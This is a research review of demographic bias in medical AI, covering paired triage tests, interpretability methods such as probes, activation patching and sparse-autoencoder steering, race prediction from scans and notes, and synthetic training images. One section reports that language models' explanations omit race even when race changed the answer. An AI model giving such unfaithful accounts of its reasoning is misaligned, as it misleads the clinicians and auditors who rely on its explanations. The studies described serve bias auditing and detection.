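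A gap this small could easily be statistically insignificant in another study. o3-mini showed no significant bias in Lee and colleagues' study, yet its averages for the most and least urgent of the 12 groups also differed by about 0.07. The evidence from the teams is stronger because the gap was so consistent in direction, though all 60 runs used the same 120 cases.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that every model has a structure that amplifies its initial gap, but this is less certain. The copies give their first answers before they communicate, so the structure cannot affect those answers. Yet Mistral's initial gap ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 across the four structures. This chance variation is larger than any change between the first answers and the final decision, so the apparent amplification may be noise.

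Wang and colleagues consider the gap harmful even though it gives Black patients more urgent care, because emergency departments have limited capacity and unnecessary tests carry risks. They report that the models were about equally accurate for both versions. However, they measured accuracy against triage levels from nurses' initial assessments, which Lee and colleagues describe as prone to mistakes. Those records cannot establish which version received the right level of care.

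### Why checking one version at a time misses the gap

One of the 120 patients was a 47-year-old man with a history of sudden cardiac arrest who had a fever two days after a medical procedure. All five copies of Qwen3 assigned the White version to level 3. For the Black version, three chose level 2 and two chose level 3, but those two switched to level 2 after reading the others' answers. Both final decisions were defensible, so a doctor who reviewed only one of the records would see nothing wrong, because the bias is the difference between them.

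Wang and colleagues had Qwen3 and Mistral explain every answer in a further set of runs. The final triage level differed between the Black and White versions in 62 of 720 pairs, but none of the 1,983 explanations in those pairs mentioned race. A model's explanation may leave out things that influenced its answer, so an auditor cannot treat the lack of any mention of race as evidence that race had no effect.

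Removing race from only the final step also failed to close the gap, changing it by no more than about 0.02. The model that made the team's decision received the case without a racial label, but it still received the five copies' triage levels, which already reflected the label. Telling the final model to ignore demographics had similarly little effect. Adding a warning about stereotypes to every prompt widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations.

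### What the proposed repair shows

Wang and colleagues propose giving each copy of the model a different version of the case, with the patient labeled White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, or with no race given. The copies then exchange answers, and the final model decides using the case without a racial label. When every copy had access to all the others' answers, the gap shrank by 67% to 94%.

That figure measures disagreement inside the team in the last round of discussion, between the copy that read "Black" and the copy that read "White". The earlier gaps instead compared final decisions for two versions of a patient. Under the repair, the team receives the same five versions whatever the real patient's race, so the label cannot systematically change the final decision, even if the discussion has no effect. The reduction shows that copies with different information tend to converge when they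 can all read one another's answers. In the chain, where they could not, the internal gap widened in three of the five models.

Removing the race label from every copy's input is simpler and also guarantees a gap of zero. Wang and colleagues tested this and found that accuracy barely changed. They argue that their method would be more useful where a model can infer race from other details in the record, but they did not test this. Neither method suits every attribute, because hiding a patient's sex or age could remove information that a doctor needs.

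### Summaries of care records

A paired test can also compare outputs that contain no explicit decision, such as summaries. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took the care records of 617 older people in London and created a gender-swapped version of each. Language models summarised both versions, and Rickman compared the summaries' emotional tone, word frequencies and themes.

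Llama 3's summaries showed no gender differences on any measure. Google's Gemma showed the largest differences, larger than those of two models from 2019. Its summaries of men's records focused more on physical and mental health problems and used more direct language, while its summaries of women's records more often played down the women's needs. A social worker who read only the summary might offer a woman less help than a man with the same record, but the study did not measure later decisions.

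The result for Llama 3 does not rule out other biases. In Lee and colleagues' triage test, the related model Llama 3.1 showed a significant effect of race but not of sex.

For longer answers, researchers often rely on expert judgement, which introduces labeller error. In the palliative care study, GPT-4o advised giving opioids to both a White and a Hispanic patient who were dying in severe pain. Only for the Hispanic patient did it add a discussion of cultural factors and possible fears of addiction. All three doctors considered this biased, but such agreement was unusual:

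| Rule for calling a pair of answers biased | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| At least two of the three doctors saw bias | 15% |
| At least one doctor saw bias | 57% |

Across all individual ratings, the rate was 26%. Akhras and colleagues found no significant difference between ethnicity, age and diagnosis, but with 84 pairs the study could easily have missed one. They repeated the questions three times at a temperature of zero. The wording varied but the meaning stayed nearly the same, so disagreement between the doctors probably matters more here than randomness in the model.

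### Questions written to provoke a biased answer

A paired test shows no difference if a model gives equally bad advice about both versions of a patient. Adversarial questions can expose some of these failures. Experts write them to elicit biased answers, often by including a false assumption. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024) introduced EquityMedQA, a group of such question sets, and used it to test Google's medical models Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2. Doctors, health equity experts and members of the public rated the answers, because people with different backgrounds may notice different harms.

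Akhras and colleagues adapted this approach for palliative care and wrote 100 questions. One question was whether to refer patients over 85 with cancer pain to a specialist, given that pain is a natural part of ageing. GPT-4o correctly recommended referral but accepted the false assumption about pain. A paired test that checked only the recommendation would have missed this error.

The doctors found bias in 33% of their ratings of the answers to these questions. The most common fault was failing to challenge the assumption in the question. In the earlier study, doctors' ratings put the rate for Med-PaLM 2 at up to 20%, but the questions were different, so the two figures do not show which model is more biased. Neither figure estimates how often biased answers occur in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the questions to provoke them.

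## Looking inside the network and reading its explanations

A paired test can only change a demographic label that appears in the prompt. Many records don't state the patient's race, yet a model may infer it from other details. Researchers who have the model's weights can look for the cause of a bias inside the network, by examining its activity or by altering that activity and seeing how the output changes. The same experiments can test whether the explanation a model gives with its answer includes the real cause.

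### Why the weights do not show a bias

When a network processes an image or a word, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Nobody assigns meanings to these numbers, and a single number seldom represents a feature such as the patient's age alone. In a layer with only two numbers, for example, one might equal disease severity plus age and the other disease severity minus age. Neither number measures age by itself, but half the difference between them is the age. A real layer may have 4,096 numbers, and age may be a weighted sum of all of them. Researchers call such a weighted sum a direction.

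To find a direction, researchers usually train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the activations. An age probe needs training examples with known ages, so this method finds only attributes that someone has thought to label. The probe must also use the right activations. In *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama models represent classes of drugs, such as stimulants and depressants. Probes that used the activations from a single token did little better than guessing, while probes that used the sum of the activations over all the tokens in the class's name were almost always right.

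### Race in X-rays and the failure of heat maps

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, a task that radiologists generally consider impossible. The AUROC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms.

Obvious explanations accounted for little of the networks' ability to predict race. Predicting it from body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, and using a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave 0.65. The networks still predicted race after the researchers removed the brightest parts of the X-rays, such as bone, and one-ninth of an image was usually enough.

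Heat maps, also called saliency maps, are a common way to explain a network's decision about an image. One type calculates how much the network's score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, then highlights the pixels with the largest effect. *Reading Race* (2021), an earlier version of the same study, reports that a team including four radiologists examined a sample of these maps and found no pattern that could explain the predictions.

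Gichoya and colleagues also covered the highlighted regions and tested the networks again. If those regions had contained all the evidence, the AUROC should have fallen to about 0.5. It stayed at 0.67 or higher, so the maps had highlighted only some of the relevant regions.

A model may use evidence that has no location in the image, such as the overall mix of greys, which a heat map cannot usefully display. *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model could predict race from a count of how many pixels have each shade of grey, which discards the anatomy. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports that it could.

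Heat maps also leave the nature of a cue unclear, because a bright patch over the collarbone could reflect the bone's position, its density or the exposure of the film. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) instead used AI-generated changes to X-rays to identify features associated with race, including the bones, the upper lungs and the position of the collarbones. Its expert panel could not tell whether the bone cue reflected biology, nutrition, environment or something else.

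Recent work gives more weight to how hospitals take the images. Gichoya and colleagues had argued that differences in imaging practice did not explain their results, but Sutariya and Petersen cite a 2024 study by Lotter that found that technical settings, such as the direction of the X-ray beam, contributed substantially to race prediction. *RadDiff* (2026) also attributes race prediction largely to non-biological factors. It compared X-rays that a classifier had confidently labelled White or Asian and described the differences in words. The classifier may not use those differences, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes the suspected cue.

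### Whether a network uses what it encodes

A network that can be trained to predict race does not necessarily use race when it diagnoses disease. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to detect disease, froze its weights and trained only a new final stage to predict race. The AUROC was 0.64, far below the figures for networks trained on race from the start. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports 0.77 for another X-ray classifier. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) reports 0.68 to 0.78 for three foundation models, which are large networks whose features other developers reuse.

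*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared a foundation model's features across sex and race on 127,118 chest X-rays. According to Sutariya and Petersen, the racial differences were larger in this model than in one trained to detect a single disease. In a related study, race was about as easy to predict from disease classifiers as from a network trained on everyday photographs. Training on diseases had therefore added little racial information, which suggests that those classifiers made little use of race as a shortcut.

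Other evidence suggests that models use shortcuts. In a 2024 MIT study, the models that predicted demographics most accurately also had the largest fairness gaps, according to Everyday AI. This is a correlation across models, so it doesn't prove that the demographic information caused the gaps.

Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, tested reliance by deleting information. For age, the method finds the direction d from the average features of patients under 60 to those of patients aged 60 or over, scaled to length 1. It then removes that direction from each patient's features x:

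new x = x − (x · d) d

It does the same for sex, then retrains a simple disease classifier on what remains. If the AUROC falls, the classifier may have been using demographics as a shortcut. But ageing and glaucoma both change the optic disc, so removing information about age may also remove real signs of disease.

To separate these explanations, Sharma paired each diseased patient with a healthy one of similar age and, where there were enough patients, the same sex. Age and sex then no longer predicted the diagnosis, so using them as a shortcut would not help, but shared biology still would. Before matching, deleting age and sex reduced the AUROC for glaucoma by up to 0.09 on one set of eye photographs. The loss disappeared in 79 age-matched pairs. For enlarged hearts on X-rays, a small loss remained after matching on age but disappeared after also matching on sex.

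Sharma concludes that all the losses are best explained as shortcuts, although the test can't reliably detect shared biology that contributes less than about 0.005 to AUROC. The results also show that the amount of demographic information in a network does not determine how much a classifier relies on it. On the glaucoma photographs, DINOv2 encoded age less strongly than the eye model RETFound but lost more accuracy when age and sex were deleted (0.090 against 0.057).

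Fine-tuning RETFound on the same photographs left its AUROC almost unchanged at about 0.83, but the correlation between age and the glaucoma score in healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50.

These experiments on classifiers also matter for generators. Models that write radiology reports often receive the X-ray through an image encoder, a network that turns the image into features. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* found that the features from one such encoder, RAD-DINO, predicted race with an AUROC of 0.78 and sex with one of almost 1.00. The part of the model that writes the report can therefore receive demographic information that isn't in the text prompt.

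Cropping the X-rays to the lungs is one possible remedy. In Sutariya and Petersen's study, it reduced the AUROC for race from 0.623 to 0.593 on images from another hospital, with almost no loss of diagnostic accuracy, but it made no difference on images from the training hospital.

### Race in notes that do not mention it

Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, looked for the same problem in text. They deleted words that state race from nursing notes on about 58,000 Black and White patients at two hospitals, in Boston and New York. Their best models could still predict race from the notes, with an AUROC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York.

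Some of the clues were medical, such as sickle cell disease and high blood pressure, which are more common in Black patients. Others suggested differences in care or attitude. Words such as "bruising" and "reddened" predicted that a patient was White, perhaps because nurses overlooked these signs on darker skin. Notes more often described Black patients as "very difficult" or "very demanding". Removing the 25 most predictive words for each race reduced the AUROC in Boston only to 0.73, so banning more words would not solve the problem.

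Adam and colleagues also asked 42 doctors to guess the race of ten patients from their notes. The doctors were right 54% of the time and called about three-quarters of their answers complete guesses, which shows that doctors would struggle to notice such clues. Even a perfect heat map of the words a model used would not help much if the reader didn't know that "bruising" was acting as a marker of race. The experiment doesn't show that the model would have beaten the doctors on those ten notes, because the researchers chose four that it had classified correctly, four that it had got wrong and two on which it was unsure.

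A simulation showed how a model could use this information to reproduce a bias in its training data. The researchers assigned an invented treatment to patients in the Boston data, giving it less often to Black patients with the same need, and trained a model on the notes without racial terms. A treatment gap of 10 percentage points in the training data led to a gap of about 3 points in the model's recommendations, and a 30-point gap led to one of nearly 10. The model reproduced only about a third of the bias, probably because it could not infer race perfectly.

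### Activation patching

Probes show what information a network contains, while activation patching tests what changes its output. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, used it on OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open language model. When asked for patients with multiple sclerosis, the model described women 94% of the time, although women make up about 76% of American patients. The researchers looked for the place where the model represents the patient's gender:

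1. Run the model on "The patient is Male" and save the activations for the word "Male" at every layer.
2. Run it on a request for a patient with multiple sclerosis and record the probability that it writes "Male".
3. Run the request again, but at one layer and one token replace the activations with the saved ones.
4. Record the new probability, then repeat for other layers and tokens.

If p is the original probability of "Male" and q the new one, the effect is

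rewrite score = (q − p) / (1 − p)

A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model is now certain to write "Male". If the replacement raised the probability from 6% to 53%, the score would be 0.47 / 0.94, or 0.5.

The largest effect came from replacing activations in layer 18, in the middle of the network, at the last piece of the disease's name. At normal strength, the replacement did not change the patient's gender for multiple sclerosis or sarcoidosis. At twice the normal strength, it made every patient male, and the text remained fluent. The layer can therefore control gender, but the experiment exaggerated its normal activity.

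Activations taken from the word "prostate" in a request about prostate cancer worked as well as those from "Male". They also changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about occupations such as nurse and secretary. The model seems to use much the same internal signal for gender whether the text states it or implies it.

Race was harder to locate than gender. For hepatitis B, where 74% of the model's patients were Asian, and sarcoidosis, where 69% were Black, both an early layer (4) and middle layers (18 to 20) affected the patient's race. Patching one layer changed race less reliably than it changed gender, but patching up to 11 neighbouring layers at once worked better.

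Ahsan and colleagues then used patching as a paired test on 1,000 hospital summaries of patients with anxiety. They removed words that revealed gender, inserted a male or female signal and asked whether the patient was at risk of depression. The model answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often with the female signal, close to the 3.6-point gap when the prompt stated the patient's gender. The gap between Black and White patients was 8.25 points with patching but 4.3 with a stated label. Patching may have revealed a bias that the label hid, or the doubled activations may have exaggerated it. The patched gap also varied greatly between the four prompts, so the results do not establish which explanation is right.

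### A latent for race and its other associations

Patching starts with a suspected attribute. A sparse autoencoder can produce a list of candidate features without being told what to look for. It is a small network that takes a layer's activations x and converts them into a longer list of latents f, most of which are zero:

f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

reconstructed x = W₂f + b₂

W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are learned weights, and σ is a function that sets weak latents to zero. Training reduces the difference between x and its reconstruction. Because only a few latents can be active at once, researchers hope that each will stand for one recognisable concept.

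Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, applied existing autoencoders to the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. They ran the models on hospital discharge summaries, only 4.3% of which mentioned race, and searched for the latents that best predicted whether a patient was Black or White. In both models, the best latent responded strongly to "African American". It also responded to conditions more common in Black patients, and to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

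To test whether this latent affects the output, they raised its value, a technique called steering, while the model read summaries of 500 patients and judged whether each might become belligerent. The share judged to be at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Steering with latents for White patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively.

The experiment shows that the latent can change the output, but it doesn't isolate race. Since the latent also responds to gunshot wounds and incarceration, raising it may add the idea of violence directly. The researchers also chose the steering strength partly by how many "yes" answers it produced on other summaries, which favours large effects. The White latents came from later layers because the middle layers contained none that responded only to race. Some latents for "white" also responded to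 "white blood cell".

In a simpler task, the models invented patients with a given condition, as GPT-4 did in Zack and colleagues' study. Ahsan and Wallace compared two remedies, an instruction to avoid stereotypes and setting the latent to zero:

| Share of Black patients | Original | With instruction | Latent set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse (2B model) | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension (2B model) | 85% | 71% | 52% |
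| Uterine fibroids (9B model) | 99% | 84% | 73% |

They treat a lower share as better but do not compare it with real patients, so the table shows how much each remedy changed the outputs, not how accurate the outputs became.

Removing the latent helped far less with realistic notes. In these tests, Ahsan and Wallace changed only the stated race and asked whether the patient was at risk of a condition or should receive pain relief. All five combinations of task and model showed a racial gap. The largest was for fibroids, where a model that answered yes for 50% of White patients would answer yes for about 62% of otherwise identical Black patients. Setting all the latents related to race to zero would reduce the 62% only to about 61%. Zeroing them made no difference in three of the five tests. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four tests but over-corrected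 in the fifth.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is concentrated in a few latents when a model writes a short invented case, but mixed with clinical concepts when it reads a long note. This fits the patching results, in which race was more dispersed than gender. Removing every latent connected with race could therefore also remove medical information the model needs.

### Explanations that leave out the cause

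A chain of thought is faithful if it includes the considerations that led to the answer. This is hard to check in ordinary use, because nobody knows the true cause of the answer. With steering, researchers know a cause because they introduced it themselves.

In the belligerence test, the models had to state the patient's race and then explain their answer. After steering, the smaller model always stated that the patient was Black, and the larger one did so 78% of the time. Yet neither model's reasoning ever mentioned race as a factor. In one case, the steered model changed its answer from no to yes and cited the patient's stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication.

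If steering added the idea of violence as well as race, it is less surprising that the explanation doesn't mention race. But a doctor reading it still couldn't tell that the original answer was no, or that a change unrelated to the patient's record had reversed it. Wang and colleagues' triage explanations never mentioned race either, and in that study the researchers had changed only the label in the prompt. Together, the two results are good evidence that a chain of thought can leave out a demographic influence on the answer, though they don't show how often this happens in larger reasoning models.

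### Models that combine images and text

*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) examined MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts chest X-ray reports. The study's autoencoder turned 4,096 activations into 16,384 latents. GPT-4o described almost every latent from examples that activated it. The researchers then tested whether a language model could use each description to predict which new examples would activate the latent.

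Only 288 latents (1.8%) had a description that predicted their activity well, scoring above 0.75 out of 1. About 46% scored below 0.5, the score expected from guessing. The clearest latents concerned medical devices, the style of the report, and findings such as a twisted aorta. GPT-4o saw only the text and not the X-rays, so it would have struggled to describe a latent that responded to a visual sign of a patient's race or sex.

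Steering often had unintended effects. Whichever latent was steered, at most 11.3% of reports showed only the intended change. When the researchers raised a latent described as relating to notification by telephone, one report gained a collapsed lung and extra fluid around the lungs. Steering to remove a demographic bias could therefore introduce false findings.

Later studies report clearer features. In *MedSAE* (2025), Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues found that latents from MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and reports, were easier to interpret than its original features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) found latents that match anatomical structures. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) looks for gender and profession in the part of Stable Diffusion that processes prompts,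 where a stereotype could affect an image before the model starts generating it.

A readable latent can still combine a disease with a demographic attribute. Sharma found that 7 of the 20 RETFound latents that best predicted glaucoma were also among the 20 that best predicted an age of 60 or over. Fewer than one would be expected by chance. But Sharma had found no sign in a matched test that glaucoma and age shared a biological signal in these features, so the mixed latents did not explain why the classifier used age.

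### Misleading names and failed searches

The description attached to a latent depends on the text researchers used to write it. One Gemma latent had the public label "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in hospital notes it responded to heart valve replacements. Another, supposedly about highways, responded to blood vessels and dialysis, probably because both subjects involve words such as "bypass". An auditor who searched the labels for medical terms would have missed both latents. Ahsan and Wallace had a language model rewrite the descriptions using clinical notes, which made them more relevant.

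Even a good label may describe only a latent's strongest responses. "African American" accurately describes a latent that Ahsan and Wallace found, but it does not indicate the latent's link with incarceration. They discovered that link by reading the passages that activated the latent.

A failed search proves little unless the researchers have shown that their method would have found the feature if it were there. Ahsan and Wallace found no middle-layer latent that responded only to White race, yet the same models can describe White patients. Sharma deleted the age direction from RETFound's features until simple probes could predict age no better than chance, but a small neural network could still distinguish patients aged 60 or over from younger ones with an AUROC of 0.72, the same as before the deletion.

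Sharma tested the method by planting a known signal, shifting the features of diseased patients along the age direction. The matched test detected the change but registered only a small part of the planted signal, because the classifier could rebuild the rest from other features. A negative result from this test therefore rules out a large effect of one particular kind, but not every way age could influence a diagnosis.

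The models in these studies are also small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters in the main language experiments. Ahsan and Wallace found a latent with similar associations in the larger gpt-oss-20b, but they report only which passages activate it. Hospitals may use much larger commercial models, which outside researchers cannot patch or steer because the weights are secret.

When a model's weights are available, a known failure in its outputs is a better starting point than an open-ended search. *PSF-Med* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to study why MedGemma 4B, Google's medical image-and-text model, sometimes changes its answer when a question is reworded. The study focused on layer 17 because activity there best predicted the changes. Researchers could do the same with pairs of cases that differ only in a demographic label, patching activations from one version into the other to find where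 the model's decisions diverge.

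## Synthetic medical images as a source of bias and as an audit tool

An auditor can run a paired test on a written case by changing a few words. Doing the same with a scan requires a generator that can alter one feature and leave the rest unchanged. Generators can also supply test images of patients from groups too rare to find in a hospital's archive. But researchers also train diagnostic models on generated scans, and a generator that depicts some groups badly can pass that fault on to every model trained on its images.

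### Rare features and copied patients

Most of the generators below learned at least partly from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. Ibrahim and colleagues used it to train their generator, CompDiff, with as few as 47 images for some intersections of age, sex and race. Dividing these groups further by disease leaves even fewer images in each. If a finding appears in 2% of X-rays, an intersection with 47 images will contain about one example. Oversampling cannot help an intersection with no examples because there is nothing to copy.

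*A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging* (Dombrowski and Kainz, 2026) studied what happens to rare features by planting artificial ones, such as a grey circle or a patch from another scan, in training images. One classifier detected the planted feature in the outputs, and another checked whether the output matched the training image that carried it. Ideally, the feature would appear in synthetic images of new patients. It is a fairness problem if the feature vanishes, and a privacy problem if it reappears only in copies of the training image.

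In one experiment, they planted a feature in a single chest X-ray, trained generators on datasets of different sizes and produced 30,000 images from each. The expected number of copies assumes that a generator reproduces every training image equally often:

| Training images | Copies expected | Copies found |
|---|---|---|
| 875 | 34.3 | 47 |
| 1,750 | 17.1 | 5 |
| 3,500 | 8.6 | 1 |
| 7,001 | 4.3 | 0 |
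| 14,003 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 28,007 | 1.1 | 0 |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence by itself, since chance would produce it about a third of the time. But chance would produce all three zeros less than once in 1,000 attempts, so the larger datasets led the generators to drop the feature. Smaller networks copied less than larger ones, but they too did so by losing rare features.

Dombrowski and Kainz then planted features in 1, 5, 10 or 20 of 38,493 images and prompted the generators. How often a feature reappeared depended on how unusual the prompt was. When 20 images with unusual report texts carried the feature, it appeared in 195 outputs, close to the expected 200, and 180 of those matched a training image. When the images shared a common report text, the feature never appeared. An unusual text leads the generator to reproduce the images trained with it. A feature planted in only one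 image never reappeared under any type of prompt.

They conclude that the models either forget a rare feature or copy the whole image, but their counts suggest some exceptions. When the prompt was the rarest diagnosis, 38 outputs contained the feature, and only 22 of those matched a training image. The matching model recognised over 96% of true matches between real images, so at that rate missed matches would explain only one or two of the other 16. Some of these 16 images may show new patients with the planted feature.

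A feature in 20 images appears in about 0.05% of the training set, while the rarest demographic intersection in the CompDiff data makes up about 0.08%. However, many other patients share each of an 80-plus Asian woman's attributes (age, sex and race), so a generator has more to learn from than it has for a grey circle. The experiments are therefore more relevant to rare implants and deformities than to demographic groups.

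### Reconstructed scans of real patients

Generative models also alter images of real patients, as in image reconstruction, which allows lower radiation doses and faster scans. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 80 devices that use AI for reconstruction. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reconstruction changes how well diagnostic models work for different patient groups.

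They added simulated noise to chest X-rays and brain MRI scans, then restored the images with three types of network: a U-Net trained only to minimise the error in each pixel, a diffusion model, and a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. They then tested the restored images with diagnostic models trained on the originals.

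Overall accuracy on X-rays, measured by average AUROC, varied by only 1% across noise levels, even though a standard measure of pixel accuracy fell by 9%. Wohlrapp and colleagues measured fairness in diagnosis by comparing groups on two rates, the share of diseased patients detected and the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged, and taking the larger gap. On the original images, this gap averaged 0.05 for sex, 0.07 for race and 0.17 for age.

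Reconstruction increased the sex gap by a median of 24%. For a gap of 0.05, this is about one percentage point, much smaller than the diagnostic models' own bias. Some individual changes reached about 5 points. Of 36 combinations of X-ray finding and network, 8 had a significantly larger sex gap after reconstruction and none had a significantly smaller one. Chance would produce about two significant changes in total. Age gaps shrank more often than they grew. None of the changes for race was significant, but those estimates were too imprecise to rule out an effect.

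The diffusion and adversarial networks, which are the more generative methods, shifted bias slightly less than the plain U-Net. Giving every demographic combination equal weight during further training reduced the median increase in the sex gap from 24% to 11%, and penalising unequal error rates reduced it to 8%. Neither remedy worked consistently on the MRI scans. Wohlrapp and colleagues recommend correcting the diagnostic model first. Their results may not carry over to radiologists, who could respond differently to the same restored image.

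### Balancing a training set with generated scans

When a dataset has too few patients from a group, one remedy is to generate synthetic images of such patients. Ktena and colleagues tested this in 2024. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a classifier trained only on the Ktena team's synthetic images had an AUROC 5.2% higher than one trained on real images. But the Ktena study used a single measure of fairness, looked at sex and race separately, and tested fairness on only one outside dataset.

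Moroianu and colleagues built RoentGen-v2, a version of Stable Diffusion trained on about 67,000 chest X-rays. Its prompts state the patient's age, race and sex, followed by the radiologist's summary of the findings. The researchers combined each summary with both sexes and four racial groups, which gave 155,928 prompts per racial group. Classifiers checked whether each image matched the requested demographics. If an image failed, the researchers regenerated it up to three times and dropped the prompt if every attempt failed.

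| Group | Real training images | Synthetic images kept | Prompts dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 45,102 | 155,728 | 0.1% |
| Black | 13,685 | 155,653 | 0.2% |
| Hispanic | 5,521 | 155,870 | under 0.1% |
| Asian | 2,452 | 97,903 | 37% |

Moroianu and colleagues report that 9.4% of all prompts failed, nearly always at the race check. About 99% of the failed prompts were for Asian patients. The researchers attribute this to the shortage of Asian patients in the training data and the lack of direct signs of race in X-rays. Scarcity probably doesn't fully explain the failures, because the training data had only about twice as many Hispanic images as Asian ones, yet almost no Hispanic prompts failed. The classifier that checked race may also have performed differently across groups. Because the filter keeps only images that this classifier recognises as Asian, the remaining images may be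 less varied than real Asian patients.

Training a classifier on the synthetic images before training it on real X-rays still improved its performance. Its AUROC on patients from the same hospital was 0.798, compared with 0.772 for a classifier trained only on real X-rays and 0.770 for one trained on real and synthetic images together. Its AUROC was also higher on all four outside collections.

The effect on fairness was less uniform. Moroianu and colleagues measured underdiagnosis, how often a classifier labels a diseased X-ray as normal. At the original hospital, the gap in underdiagnosis between the best-served and worst-served combinations of sex and race fell from 26 to 21 percentage points. But the corresponding gap in AUROC stayed at 0.149, and Asian women were the only one of the eight groups whose AUROC did not improve significantly. In one external dataset, the AUROC gap between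 combinations of sex and age rose from 0.295 to 0.315.

Ji, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography*, introduced ChexGen, a model trained on about 960,000 image-text pairs from eight public datasets. They used it to generate extra patients from under-represented groups until each group was as large as the majority. The lowest F1 score for any racial group rose from 0.321 to 0.394 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). The gap between the best and worst racial groups fell from 2.9 to 1.2 points. Because the synthetic patients also enlarged the training set, some of the gain may come from having more images rather than a better balance.

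Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) separate these effects in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, a study of chest CT scans from COVID-19 patients. They first trained some classifiers on 40,000 demographically balanced synthetic images and others on 58,499 synthetic images with the same demographic mix as the real data, then trained both types further on the same real images. The balanced set gave better results throughout, despite being smaller. The difference was about 0.12 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of accuracy on which 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

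The CT study also reports that a classifier trained on the balanced set and then on 585 real images outperformed one trained on 58,499 real images. The reduction in real data is smaller than these figures suggest, because the generator had learned from 62,829 other real images. According to the paper's description of its data, those images were also the test set for this comparison. The synthetic images may therefore have given the classifier indirect information about the test patients.

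### Composing patients missing from the data

RoentGen-v2 has to extract both demographics and medical findings from one text prompt. When Ibrahim and colleagues removed the demographics from such prompts, image quality improved, with the Fréchet distance falling from 94.5 to 70.9, but the patient's sex then matched the intended one only about half the time. CompDiff handles demographics separately from the text:

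1. Separate encoders convert age, sex and race into lists of numbers. Age is a continuous value, so the model can apply what it learns from 75-year-olds to 82-year-olds.
2. Small networks combine the attributes in pairs, and another network merges the pairs.
3. The results become four tokens, one for each attribute and one for the combination, which the generator receives together with the text.
4. During training, additional networks have to recover the attributes from these tokens, which stops the demographic information from getting lost on the way to the generator.

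The model can therefore learn about old age mostly from White patients, learn about features associated with Asian patients from younger people, and combine the two. A simpler way of merging the attributes also worked in place of the pairing in step 2, but the separate encoders were essential. When the researchers replaced them with a single joint representation, the patient's sex was again right only half the time.

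To test whether CompDiff can generate combinations absent from its training data, Ibrahim and colleagues removed eight intersections from one copy of the data and eight others from a second copy. On each copy, they trained CompDiff, RoentGen-v2 and FairDiffusion, which adjusts each group's weight during training. They ran each training three times, for 18 models in total.

CompDiff had the lowest average Fréchet distance in all 16 withheld intersections when the image features came from a radiology network, and in 12 of 16 when they came from a network trained on everyday photographs. Its average advantage over RoentGen-v2 was statistically significant, but the interval for its advantage over FairDiffusion just included zero.

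Two radiologists, both co-authors, then rated images from the withheld intersections without knowing their source:

| Source | Realism (1 to 5) | Match with the requested findings (−2 to +2) |
|---|---|---|
| CompDiff | 4.17 | +0.47 |
| FairDiffusion | 4.13 | +0.01 |
| RoentGen-v2 | 2.36 | −0.05 |
| Real X-rays | 4.92 | +0.75 |

CompDiff's images matched the requested findings significantly better than those of either comparison model. The radiologists preferred its images to FairDiffusion's for realism by only 44 to 35, a difference that could easily be chance. The radiologists did not rate whether an image showed a patient of the requested race.

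The only check for race was a classifier, and CompDiff did slightly worse on it. In models trained on the full data, the classifier's prediction matched the requested race in 94.9% of CompDiff's images, 98.0% of RoentGen-v2's and 97.4% of FairDiffusion's. CompDiff's age error was also larger, at 8.7 years compared with 6.5 for RoentGen-v2 and 8.0 for FairDiffusion. With three training runs per method, these differences were not statistically significant.

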